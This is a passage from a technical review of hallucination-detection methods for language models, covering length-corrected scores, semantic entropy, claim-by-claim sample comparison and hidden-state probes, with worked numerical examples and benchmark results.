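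The patterns also differ between models. When HALT was trained on Llama's probabilities and tested on those of Qwen2.5-7B, its macro-F1 fell from 67 to 54. Each model therefore needs its own detector, although training one takes only minutes on a single GPU. HALT scores only the whole answer, so it can't locate errors.

### Subtracting the length trend

Vashurin and colleagues correct existing scores by removing the part that length predicts. They fit a straight line to the scores of many answers and subtract its prediction from each new score:

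predicted score = α × length + β

corrected score = score − predicted score

Suppose each token in a typical answer has a probability of 0.9, so −log P rises by about 0.105 per token. The line predicts a score of 0.5 for a 5-token answer and 21.1 for a 200-token answer. Subtracting the prediction gives typical answers of either length a corrected score of zero. A 200-token answer with a score of 24 has a corrected score of 2.9, which suggests unusual uncertainty.

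This needs no correctness labels, but it assumes that longer answers are no worse, which is sometimes false. On RAGTruth, Agnimo and colleagues found hallucinations in 27% of the shortest fifth of Llama-2-13B's answers and 85% of the longest fifth. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.75 there, higher than any of their 46 detectors. Removing the whole trend would discard that information. For such tasks, Vashurin and colleagues use labelled examples to fit a second line for how quality changes with length, then add that part of the trend back.

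They measured the benefit by discarding the riskiest answers first and checking how much the average quality of the rest improved. On this scale, 0 is no better than discarding answers at random and 1 is the best possible order. These are the average gains from the correction:

| Score corrected | Translation | One-sentence summaries | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | +0.09 | +0.03 | 0.00 |
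| Perplexity | +0.05 | +0.01 | +0.09 |
| Mean token entropy | +0.08 | +0.01 | +0.08 |

The models had 8 or 9 billion parameters, and none of the tasks involved long factual texts, so the gains may not carry over to a biography. The correction also can't stop the other tokens in a long answer from diluting the effect of one bad token on the average. It subtracts the same amount from both 200-token texts in the perplexity table because they have the same length, so their average negative log-probabilities still differ by only 0.015. The same bad token makes a difference 40 times as large in a 5-token answer.

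## Comparing several answers to a short question

The token probabilities of a single answer reflect uncertainty about both the fact and its wording. Sampling several answers to the same question and comparing their meanings can separate the two. If a model has learned that Marrow was born in 1871, nearly every sample will give that year, perhaps in different words. If it hasn't, the samples might give 1874, 1871 and 1869. A detector can use this disagreement as a sign of guessing without having the correct year.

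Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use the term "confabulations" for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that rerunning the same prompt can change them. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Their detector, semantic entropy, measures how much the sampled answers vary in meaning. Three of the four researchers published an earlier version in 2023.

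### From ten samples to one score

The model first gives its main answer, which the detector has to judge, at a temperature of 0.1. It then answers the question ten more times at a temperature of 1.0.

Next, an entailment model checks whether pairs of these answers imply each other. The implication has to hold in both directions, because a more specific answer such as "March 1871" implies a vaguer one such as "1871", but not the reverse. The entailment model also needs the question as input, since "1871" doesn't state anything by itself.

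The detector then sorts the answers into clusters, one at a time. It compares each new answer with the first member of every existing cluster, and if none matches, the answer starts a new cluster. Finally, it computes the entropy over the clusters:

SE = −Σ P(C) × log P(C)

P(C) is the estimated probability that an answer has the meaning shared by cluster C. The simplest estimate is the share of samples in the cluster. Suppose that six of the ten samples give 1874, three give 1871 and one gives 1869:

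| Cluster | Samples | P(C) | −P(C) × log P(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1874 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| 1871 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| 1869 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |

The sum is 0.90 nats, the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms. If all ten samples gave the same year, P(C) would be 1 and the entropy would be 0. If they gave ten different years, the entropy would be log 10, or 2.30, the maximum for ten samples.

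This score describes the question rather than a particular answer, so the detector would assign 0.90 to both 1874 and 1871, although only 1871 is true. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) argues that the answer and the uncertainty should come from the same distribution, so it evaluates the answer that belongs to the most probable cluster.

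Entropy can also be high when every answer is correct. If the question is "Name a moss that grows in Yorkshire", ten samples could contain ten different mosses that all grow there.

### With and without token probabilities

Counting samples requires only text-only access. Farquhar and colleagues call this version discrete semantic entropy, and they developed it because GPT-4 did not expose its token probabilities at the time. Their standard version requires probability access and weights each sample by its sequence probability:

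P(C) = (sum of P(answer) over the samples in C) / (sum of P(answer) over all samples)

Suppose "1874" has a probability of 0.40, "1871" 0.35 and "1869" 0.01. The three clusters then have weights of 6 × 0.40, 3 × 0.35 and 1 × 0.01, ignoring the length correction that Farquhar and colleagues apply first. The entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.63, mainly because the single sample of "1869" now has almost no weight.

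The two versions perform about equally well on short answers, so a user who sees only text loses little with this method. Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, tested both on five question sets, with ten samples per question. For Falcon-7B, the average AUROC was 0.740 with token probabilities and 0.737 with counting alone. For Llama-2-7B, it was 0.815 and 0.814. For one model in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026), counting was better on all eight question sets, by 0.01 to 0.14.

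Counting is coarser, though, because five samples can produce only seven different scores. Many questions therefore get the same score, and every question on which all the samples agree gets exactly 0.

### How well it detects errors

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open-weight chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. They took 400 questions each from TriviaQA, SQuAD, Natural Questions, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and SVAMP (elementary-school maths problems). They left out the passages that accompany some of the questions, because the models made too few errors when given the passages. The models answered in one sentence, averaging 96 characters, and GPT-4 compared each answer with a reference answer.

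These are the average AUROCs over the 30 combinations of model and question set:

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), with the sampled answers and worked examples in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Entropy without grouping by meaning | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on hidden states | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy's average scores also varied little across model families and sizes, from 0.78 to 0.81. The test counted every wrong answer as an error, including those the model gave consistently, so these scores probably understate how well the method detects guesses.

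Later results depend heavily on the questions. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on TriviaQA with Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 0.66 for sequence probability. On a set of medical questions, both scored 0.69, so the extra samples did not help.

When answers are only a few words long, comparing their words may work as well as comparing their meanings, because there are few ways to write a name or a date. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tested this on TriviaQA with two 3-billion-parameter models. Word overlap scored 0.84 on Llama and 0.87 on Qwen, while semantic entropy scored 0.69 and 0.89. But the models answered only 5 to 12 of the 200 questions correctly, so the confidence intervals are too wide to show which method is better.

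### Errors that every sample repeats

If all ten samples give the year as 1874, semantic entropy is 0, whether or not the year is right. The samples can all agree by chance, since a model that gives 1874 a probability of 0.9 will produce it ten times out of ten in 35% of cases. Drawing more samples would eventually turn up other answers in those cases, but it can't help when the model has learned the wrong year and gives it a probability close to 1. Farquhar warned of this when the paper came out, according to the University of Oxford (2024).

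Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how serious the problem is. They called an error self-consistent if 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 all had the same meaning as the model's wrong main answer. They then tested detectors separately on these errors and on the others, with four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and two question sets:

| Detector | AUROC, inconsistent errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
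|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |

The result for semantic entropy largely follows from how the test was designed, since Tan and colleagues selected the errors by the same agreement between samples that semantic entropy measures. The result can even fall below 0.5 because some correct answers come with disagreeing samples and therefore get higher risk scores than these errors. The drop in the other two detectors is more informative because neither compares samples.

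Larger models don't seem to make fewer self-consistent errors. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the number of these errors stayed stable or rose slightly as Qwen and Llama models grew from 1 to 72 billion parameters, while inconsistent errors became much rarer. If that pattern continues, semantic entropy will miss a growing share of errors as models get larger.

Common misconceptions are one likely source of wrong answers that a model gives consistently. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, and found an AUROC of 0.58. Wrong answers had a higher average entropy than correct ones (0.115 against 0.060), but the two groups overlapped too much for reliable detection. The test used only five samples at a temperature of 0.7, settings that tend to produce less disagreement than those of Farquhar and colleagues.

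Many self-consistent errors are specific to one model. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. A second model could therefore help detect many errors that resampling the first one can't.

### The answers that the samples miss

Token probabilities can show some uncertainty even when the sampled answers agree. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), which covers GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and a Llama model, found that these probabilities often remained informative in such cases. Agreement and token probabilities can still both fail when the model repeats an error and gives its tokens high probabilities.

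*Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues, 2026) uses the probabilities of the sampled answers to estimate how likely the model is to give an answer not in the sample. If the different answers in a sample have a combined probability of 0.8, the model would give some other answer 20% of the time. If their combined probability is only 0.4, it would do so 60% of the time. Semantic entropy rescales the observed probabilities to add up to 1 in both cases, so it can give both questions the same score.

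Evidential semantic entropy keeps the missing probability and divides it equally among the meanings it has identified and one extra category for all other answers, then computes the entropy. In an example about whose coronation a march was written for, the score is 1.83 bits when 20% of the probability is missing and 2.20 bits when 60% is missing. The method also allows for vague answers. It treats "Queen Elizabeth" as compatible with "Queen Elizabeth II", whereas ordinary semantic entropy treats them as separate meanings.

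Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues tested the method on very short answers from ten models released in 2023, using four question sets and five samples per question. Across the 40 combinations of model and question set, it beat semantic entropy significantly more often than chance would predict, but the gains were small. For the instruction-tuned Falcon-40B, AUROC rose by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points, which is less than the margin of error of roughly two to three points on each figure.

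Evidential semantic entropy can help when a model's samples agree on a wrong answer. In one case, Falcon was asked who created the fictional Sergeant Cuff and answered Charles Dickens instead of Wilkie Collins. The samples agreed, so semantic entropy was 0. Evidential semantic entropy was 0.47, because about 20% of the probability was missing from the sample. It was only 0.28 for a correct answer on which the samples also agreed.

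The method needs access to the model's probabilities and is poorly suited to longer answers. The probability of a sequence shrinks with its length, so a sample of long texts would leave out nearly all of the total probability, even if the model gave the same facts every time.

### Mistakes in grouping

Semantic entropy also depends on which answers the entailment model treats as equivalent. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, the samples gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" and "1 October 1998". The detector put them in different clusters and flagged the answer, although the dates didn't conflict. The opposite mistake can hide an error. A blog post by OATML (2024), the Oxford research group behind the method, describes a question about what encephalitis inflames. The entailment model treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as equivalent, so the detector missed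 the disagreement between them.

Answers can also be grouped without an entailment model. Raveendran and colleagues convert each answer, together with the question, into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and group answers whose embeddings are close together. This method had the best or joint best AUROC in 15 of 20 combinations of model and question set. But its average gain over semantic entropy was below 0.01 for both Falcon-7B and Llama-2-7B, and the researchers had used labelled answers to tune the grouping for each combination. The results show that embeddings can replace the entailment model, but not that they group answers better.

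### The cost of sampling

To take ten samples, the model must generate ten more answers, which the detector then has to group. The detector compares nine pairs if all ten answers agree and 45 if they all differ, checking each pair in both directions. OATML estimates that the whole process takes roughly ten times the computation of a single answer, though it considers five samples enough for most purposes. The added cost may be very small for a one-line answer, but it can matter for a service that answers millions of questions.

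*When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) puts the usual overhead of comparing several answers at five to ten times and notes that probes can avoid most of it by predicting semantic entropy from the model's hidden states.

### From a phrase to a sentence

Longer answers are less likely to entail each other. "1874" and "in 1874" do, but "She was born in Leeds in 1874" and "She was born in 1874, the daughter of a printer" don't, even though they agree on the year. If each of ten samples adds a different detail, the detector puts them in ten clusters, and the entropy calculated from the cluster counts is 2.30, the same as for ten different years.

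In *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025) found that the number of clusters tended to rise with average answer length, with a rank correlation of 0.83, in answers of up to 14 words that Llama-3.1-8B gave to SQuAD questions. Some of the extra clusters may reflect real uncertainty, if harder questions lead to longer answers.

Their remedy is to skip the clusters and measure how similar each pair of answers is:

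SNNE = −(1/n) × Σᵢ log Σⱼ exp(f(aᵢ, aⱼ) / τ)

SNNE stands for semantic nearest neighbor entropy. In the formula, n is the number of sampled answers, f is the similarity of two answers, and τ controls how strongly the most similar pairs dominate. The inner sum adds up each answer's similarity to all the answers, including itself. The minus sign makes the score higher when the answers are less similar, and a higher score means a higher risk of hallucination.

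If the entailment model puts three answers in three separate clusters, the entropy computed from the cluster counts is log 3, or 1.10, however close the answers are in meaning. With τ = 1 and a similarity of 1 between each answer and itself, SNNE is −1.97 if every pair of different answers has a similarity of 0.8 and −1.64 if every pair has a similarity of 0.2. The less similar answers get the higher risk score, since −1.64 is greater than −1.97.

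Nguyen and colleagues compared the methods on the same five question sets that Farquhar and colleagues had used, asking for brief answers. These are the average AUROCs for three models:

| | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 2.3 words | 4.1 words | 4.9 words |
| Entropy without grouping | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
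| SNNE | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

Semantic entropy didn't get worse as the answers grew from two words to five, but SNNE's lead over it widened. Farquhar and colleagues' average of 0.79 for full sentences is also evidence against a sudden collapse, although they grouped those answers with GPT-3.5 rather than a small entailment model.

The weakness is clearer in tasks where a whole sentence has to match. Nguyen and colleagues had Phi-3-mini write one-sentence news summaries and email subject lines. They measured how well each score ranked the outputs by quality, on the same scale as Vashurin and colleagues, where 1 is a perfect ranking. With one of their two quality measures, semantic entropy scored 0.36 and entropy without grouping scored 0.43, so grouping by meaning made the ranking worse here. SNNE scored 0.64.

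In these comparisons, Nguyen and colleagues used word overlap both to measure similarity and to decide whether short answers were correct, which could favour their method, SNNE. When they replaced word overlap with the entailment model's scores in the summary test, SNNE still reached 0.57, so most of its lead there doesn't depend on shared words.

Measuring similarity by word overlap can also make contradictory answers look consistent. "She was born in 1874" and "She was born in 1871" share four of their five words in the same order, so their similarity is 0.8. "She was born in 1874" and "Her birth year was 1874" have a similarity of only 0.4, although they mean the same thing. Asking for the year alone avoids this problem. Farquhar and colleagues do something similar for paragraphs by turning each claim into questions with short answers.

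## Comparing several long answers claim by claim

If a model writes Ilse Marrow's biography twice, the two texts will probably cover different parts of her life as well as disagree on some facts. One might describe her childhood in Leeds and the other her handbook of mosses. Neither text entails the other, so semantic entropy puts them in separate clusters even if they don't contradict each other. Comparing whole texts therefore can't distinguish an omission from a disagreement.

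A long answer often omits claims that other answers to the same prompt make. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) had five models answer 900 prompts, then sampled ten more answers to each prompt. The first answers averaged 80 to 156 words, depending on the model and topic. All the answers to a prompt together typically made two to three times as many different claims as the first answer alone. For biographies, a confidence score computed from the semantic entropy of the whole texts had a correlation of only 0.31 to 0.47 with the share of claims that were true (1 would be a perfect linear relationship). For questions about science and geography, the correlation was between −0.05 and 0.31, so the score was useless for some models.

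### Splitting, scoring and combining

Claim-level methods avoid the problem by splitting the answer into claims or sentences and scoring each one. If the user also wants a grade for the whole text, these methods combine the scores.

Marrow's biography splits into the six claims from before. To score them, suppose the model writes five more biographies, and the detector checks what each one implies about each claim:

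| Claim in the first biography | Samples that support it | Samples that contradict it | Samples that omit it | Share in support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "botanist" (true) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| "Leeds" (true) | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| "1874" (false) | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0.4 |
| "Edinburgh" (true) | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.2 |
| "handbook" (true) | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0.6 |
| "Linnean Medal" (false) | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.2 |

The last column is a confidence score, and the risk score is 1 minus that number. With a confidence cut-off of 0.5, the detector flags both false claims and one true claim, Edinburgh. Its AUROC on these six claims is 0.81. No cut-off can separate Edinburgh from the false claim about the medal, because a true detail that the model rarely mentions gets as little support as an invented one.

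The six scores average 0.53, which is a rough estimate of the share of true claims. The actual share is 0.67. A cautious user might take the lowest score instead, which is 0.2 here. Bouchard and colleagues found that using the lowest score lowered the correlation with the actual share of true claims by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. In a text with 25 claims, the samples will often omit at least one true claim.

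### Checking each sentence against new samples

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, developed an early method of this kind for models that, like ChatGPT at the time, returned only text. SelfCheckGPT scores sentences rather than claims. The model writes its main answer at a temperature of 0 and then 20 more at a temperature of 1.0. For every sentence and every sample, the detector asks a language model whether the sample supports the sentence:

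risk(sentence) = (1/N) × Σ xₙ

N is the number of samples, and xₙ is 0 if the reply is "Yes", 1 if it is "No" and 0.5 if it is anything else. If 14 of the 20 samples don't support a sentence, its risk score is 0.7. The biographies in the test averaged eight sentences, so checking one biography takes 160 requests in addition to generating the 20 samples. The judge also has to be fairly capable, since a smaller GPT-3 model and LLaMA could not do this task in early trials.

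Manakul and colleagues tried four other ways to compare a sentence with the samples. One uses an entailment model, and another finds the most similar sentence in each sample. A third generates multiple-choice questions about the sentence and checks whether the main answer and the samples lead to the same choices. The fourth counts words and short word sequences in the main answer and the samples to approximate the token probabilities that the user can't see. If "1874" is rare in the samples, it gets a low probability.

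Manakul and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT on 238 biographies written by GPT-3. Annotators labelled all 1,908 sentences and found 40% entirely hallucinated, 33% partly false and 27% accurate. The main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve. A random detector would score 73 out of 100 on it, because 73% of the sentences were at least partly false. A detector using GPT-3's own token probabilities scored 83. The researchers report considerably higher scores for SelfCheckGPT, although it needs less access to the model.

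It is unclear how far this result carries over to newer models, because GPT-3 got so much wrong. The newer models that Bouchard and colleagues tested got between 35% and 53% of their biography sentences entirely right. Many of the rest presumably mixed true and false claims, which a single score per sentence can't separate.

### Claim-response entailment

LUQ, a method that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, compares each sentence with the samples using an entailment model. A variant, LUQ-atomic, does the same for claims. Bouchard and colleagues call the general approach claim-response scoring, and in its simplest form, claim-response entailment, the confidence in a claim s is

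c(s) = (1/m) × Σⱼ p(yⱼ entails s)

where y₁ to yₘ are the sampled answers and p is the entailment model's probability. If the entailment model were always certain and correct, c(s) would be the last column of the Marrow table.

An entailment model also gives a probability that the sample contradicts the claim and a probability that it neither entails nor contradicts it. LUQ leaves out the last of these and divides the probability of entailment by the sum of the probabilities of entailment and contradiction. A third version uses 1 minus the probability of contradiction, so a sample that omits a claim doesn't lower the claim's confidence. Although this seems fairer, it would lower AUROC in the example from 0.81 to 0.75 and give the medal a confidence of 1.0, since no sample denies that Marrow won it.

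Bouchard and colleagues compared all three versions, and plain entailment had the highest AUROC for every model on both of their datasets. So a claim's omission from other answers is evidence against it, even though it isn't a contradiction, because a model that invents a medal in one biography probably won't invent the same medal in the next.

### Matching claims and drawing graphs

Entailment models can struggle when one of the two texts is long. Another variant, LUQ-pair, therefore splits the samples too, and compares each sentence only with its closest match in each sample:

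c(s) = (1/m) × Σⱼ max p(s′ entails s), taking the maximum over all sentences s′ in yⱼ

Matching claims this way means comparing each claim in the answer with every claim in every sample. With ten samples, and 25 claims in the answer and in each sample, that is about 6,250 comparisons per answer. Bouchard and colleagues considered this too much computation, so they matched only sentences.

Jiang and colleagues proposed a graph-based method in 2024. It pools all the different claims from all the answers and draws a link between a claim and each answer that entails it. Counting a claim's links gives the claim-response score again, but other measures also take account of indirect connections. Closeness centrality adds up the number of steps from a claim to every other claim and answer:

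closeness = smallest possible total distance / actual total distance

In the Marrow example, Edinburgh and the medal each have one link. Suppose the sample that mentions Edinburgh makes four other claims, while the one that mentions the medal makes only two. If the graph contains the five samples and seven claims (the six above and the birth year 1871), the smallest possible total distance for a claim is 17 steps. The totals are 29 for Edinburgh and 33 for the medal, so their closeness scores are 17/29 = 0.59 and 17/33 = 0.52. Edinburgh scores slightly higher because it appears alongside more of the other claims. An invented claim would gain in the same way if it appeared in an otherwise typical biography.

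### Turning each claim into a question

A detector can also avoid omissions by asking about each claim directly. In the long-form version of semantic entropy, Farquhar and colleagues use a language model to split the text into claims and write questions that each claim would answer. The original model answers every question several times, and the detector computes the semantic entropy of these short answers. For "1874", the question might be "In what year was Ilse Marrow born?", so every sample has to give a year. Obeso and colleagues later compared this method with probes on long text.

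Some claims are hard to turn into good questions. "What medal did Ilse Marrow win?" presupposes that she won one. Bouchard and colleagues discuss the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor". Ryan is also a comedian and a writer, so "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several correct answers, and getting different ones doesn't indicate an error. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" has only one correct answer, but the wording reveals it. Asking what professions she held works better, but that question corresponds to a whole sentence rather than a single claim.

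Another weakness of the question-based scores in their study is that they compare the new answers with one another, not with the claim. If the biography says 1874 but the model answers 1871 every time, the answers all agree and the false claim gets full confidence.

### Testing the methods side by side

Bouchard and colleagues tested these methods on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick, using two datasets. One has 500 requests for biographies from Min and colleagues. The other, FactScore-STEM-Geo, is new and has 400 questions, 100 each about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves in the human body and mountains. Gemini 2.5 Flash split each answer into claims or sentences and checked each one against the relevant Wikipedia article.

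These are the average AUROCs over the five models, using the best version of each method for each model:

| Method | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Claims, compared with whole samples | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Claims, graph-based | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Claims, turned into questions | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Claims, stated confidence | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Sentences, compared with whole samples | 0.69 | 0.62 |
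| Sentences, matched with similar sentences | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Sentences, turned into questions | 0.67 | 0.59 |

Claim-response entailment did as well as the more complex graph measures. It had the highest AUROC in two of the ten combinations of model and dataset (Bouchard and colleagues write three, but their results table has two) and was within 0.01 of the best method in the others. The best of the five graph measures led it by at most 0.009, and even that small lead may come from picking the best of five. Claim-response entailment also had the highest area under the precision-recall curve in all ten combinations.

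Turning claims into questions did much worse. Stated confidence, which needs no extra samples, had a higher average than this method on both datasets. In the original work, Farquhar and colleagues reported better results with larger units that often contained several claims, which fits the Katherine Ryan example. Unlike the other methods, the question method usually worked better with sentences than with claims, in seven of the ten combinations.

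For all five models on both datasets, the best claim-level method had a higher AUROC than the best sentence-level method. But the two tasks differ. A sentence counts as false if any part of it lacks support, so only 35% to 58% of sentences were correct, compared with 65% to 79% of claims. The researchers also removed subjective claims but kept every sentence. The sentence labels are also less reliable. When GPT-4o regraded a sample, it agreed with Gemini on 89% to 92% of claims but only 82% to 85% of sentences, so some of the gap in AUROC may reflect noisier labels rather than worse detection.

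Five samples worked nearly as well as ten. Going from one sample to three raised the AUROC of the claim-response scores by 0.05 to 0.07, but using more than five typically added less than 0.01.

Claim scores also make it possible to edit an answer by removing the doubtful claims. When Bouchard and colleagues dropped the half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's biography claims with the lowest confidence, the share of true claims rose from 72% to about 90%. But out of 100 claims, 72 of them true, this filter would remove 27 true claims along with 23 false ones, leaving 45 true and 5 false.

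Every subject in these tests has a Wikipedia article, and for the science and geography questions the researchers chose the topics with the longest articles. Answers about a botanist too obscure to have an article could be harder to check, because the samples may leave out true details about her more often.

### Adapting methods made for short answers

In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) asked whether detectors designed for short answers can score the claims in a long one. They took methods that use token probabilities, hidden states, repeated answers or self-evaluation, and tried three ways of applying them to a claim such as "Ilse Marrow was born in 1874".

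The simplest way to score a claim is to treat it as the answer to the original request for a biography. In the second way, a language model writes a question that the claim answers, and the detector scores the claim as an answer to that question. The third way also has the model answer the new question. If its answer means the same as the claim, the detector scores the answer. If not, the claim gets the highest possible risk score. If the model now answers 1871, the claim with the false year would therefore get the highest score, while the question-based scores of Bouchard and colleagues would miss the error.

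Bakman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on 50 requests for biographies and 50 questions from LongFact, which covers 38 topics. The third way generally worked best and the first worst. Writing five questions per claim and averaging the scores nearly always helped. The methods still did noticeably worse than on the short answers of TriviaQA, and worse on the broad LongFact questions than on biographies.

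Bakman and colleagues' results support using questions to adapt a short-answer detector to long text. They don't show that an adapted detector beats comparing claims directly with samples, because the study didn't include claim-response entailment. The results therefore don't necessarily conflict with the other study, where questions did poorly.

### False claims that build on earlier ones

A model bases each sentence on what it has already written, so an early mistake can lead to a series of later ones. In *IUQ*, Fan, Duan and Xu (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B about Rory Byrne, an engineer and car designer. The model described him as an Irish architect and credited him with a firm, a tower and two awards. All 11 claims in the text were false. Three of the five sampled texts supported the claim that he was an architect, giving it a support score of 0.6. Three also supported the claim that he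 had influenced architecture worldwide, which is a natural claim to add once the model has called him an architect.

IUQ, short for interrogative uncertainty quantification, takes the claims out of this context. For each claim, the model writes up to three questions and answers them in a separate session. When asked for Byrne's profession three times, Llama answered once that he was an architect and twice that he was a civil engineer. The model then estimates how much each answer contradicts the claim and everything before it in the text. Here the estimates were 50%, 100% and 100%. The claim's faithfulness, F, is 1 minus their average, or 0.17.

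IUQ also passes the penalty for an unfaithful claim on to the claims that follow:

W(cᵢ) = Σⱼ (1 − F(cⱼ)) × exp(−λ(i − j)), summing over j = 1 to i

W is the total penalty for the i-th claim, and λ controls how quickly the effect of earlier claims fades. The final risk score rises with this penalty and falls with the claim's support in the samples. The two parts can detect different errors. For example, one of the awards invented for Byrne had a faithfulness of 0.72 because texts that name other awards hardly contradict it, but only one of the five texts supported it.

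Fan and colleagues tested six models on 50 people and 50 LongFact topics. These are the average AUROCs:

| Method | Biographies | LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| Support in the samples | 0.833 | 0.723 |
| Closeness centrality | 0.841 | 0.714 |
| IUQ | 0.864 | 0.740 |

The gain over support alone is modest. When Fan and colleagues removed the step that passes on the penalty, the average AUROC across the four models tested fell from 0.856 to 0.849 on biographies and from 0.738 to 0.733 on LongFact. About three quarters of the gain remained, so asking about each claim out of context contributes more than modelling how errors spread. The method can't help with a falsehood that the model has learned and repeats every time.

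Token probabilities did far worse in the same test. For the five open-weight models, claim-conditioned probability averaged an AUROC of 0.65 on biographies and 0.53 on LongFact, compared with 0.85 and 0.73 for support in the samples. A method that needs only the model's text output can therefore beat one that needs more access to the model on long answers, if the user can pay to generate the samples.

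### The cost for 20 claims

Suppose an answer contains 20 claims and the detector uses ten samples. With claim-response entailment, the model writes ten more full answers. With questions, it writes one question per claim and answers each question 11 times, once as a reference and ten times for comparison. Using the cost formulas that Bouchard and colleagues give, the requests to a language model are:

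| Step | Claim-response entailment | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Split the first answer | 1 | 1 |
| Sample full answers | 10 | 0 |
| Write questions | 0 | 20 |
| Answer questions | 0 | 220 |
| Total | 11 | 241 |

Both methods also make 200 comparisons, one for each combination of claim and sample, which a small entailment model can handle. If a large language model made these comparisons, as in the best-known version of SelfCheckGPT, the totals would be 211 and 441 requests. The difference in computation is somewhat smaller than the difference in requests, because answering a question about a birth year takes far fewer tokens than writing a biography.

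The graph-based method takes about 31 requests and 600 comparisons, because it also has to split the samples and merge their claims. Fan and colleagues estimate that IUQ uses 47% more tokens than the graph-based method, but their baseline includes checking the claims against Wikipedia, which is needed only for testing. Without that step, IUQ's extra stages add about 80%.

### Errors from splitting

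Every claim-level score depends on the language model that splits the answer into claims. In Bouchard and colleagues' study, two team members checked 410 claims from 15 answers. Only one claim misstated the original text, and the model left out three, but 13 made no sense without their context, which is a particular problem for question-based methods.

A claim can also still contain more than one fact. Bakman and colleagues found that their model often left several claims in one sentence, so they ran every sentence through a second round of splitting. One of the resulting claims was that the game *World of Warcraft* "has drawn millions of players since its release in 2004". The number of players and the year could each be wrong, but the claim gets only one score.

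Splitting too finely causes the opposite problem. The instructions that Bouchard and colleagues gave their model include a worked example that lists separately that the astronaut Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot, that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11, and that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969. If he had never been the pilot, this single error would count as three false claims. Similarly, splitting Marrow's medal into "won a medal" and "won the Linnean Medal" would lower her biography's share of true claims from 67% to 57%, even though the text would be the same.

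## Training a probe on the model's hidden states

A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's hidden states whether an answer is false. The model already computes those states as it writes, so a probe needs no extra requests, while comparing samples claim by claim can take dozens or even hundreds for one answer. However, the user needs access to the model's internals, and someone has to train the probe first.

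### Building a probe

Training usually starts with questions that have known answers. The model answers each question, and a program or an LLM judge (a language model that grades answers) compares that answer with the known one. False answers get the label 1 and correct ones get 0, so the false answer "Ilse Marrow was born in 1874" gets a 1.

The researchers also save hidden states from each answer. A model with 32 layers computes 32 of them for every token, or 320 for a ten-token answer, and most probes use just one. Researchers typically train probes on several combinations of layer and token, then keep the one that does best on answers left out of the training. The last token of the answer is a common choice because its hidden state can reflect the whole answer. Earlier hidden states can't reflect later tokens, so the one for "born" can't reflect a year that comes after it. Middle to late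 layers tend to work best.

The simplest probe is a logistic classifier:

risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The product w · h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. If h were three numbers long, say (0.5, −1.2, 2.0), with weights (0.8, −0.5, 0.3) and b = −0.6, then w · h would be 1.6. Adding b gives 1.0, so the risk score would be 1 / (1 + exp(−1.0)), or about 0.73.

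Training adjusts w and b to make this loss as small as possible over all the labelled answers:

loss = −Σ [yᵢ × log(riskᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) × log(1 − riskᵢ)]

yᵢ is the label of answer i. A false answer with a risk score of 0.73 adds 0.31 to the loss, and one with a score of 0.1 adds 2.30. For a model whose hidden states have 4,096 numbers, the probe has only 4,097 values to learn. Once it has learned them, the software applies the formula to each new answer during the same forward pass, the run through the layers that produces the text.

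### Learning from labelled statements

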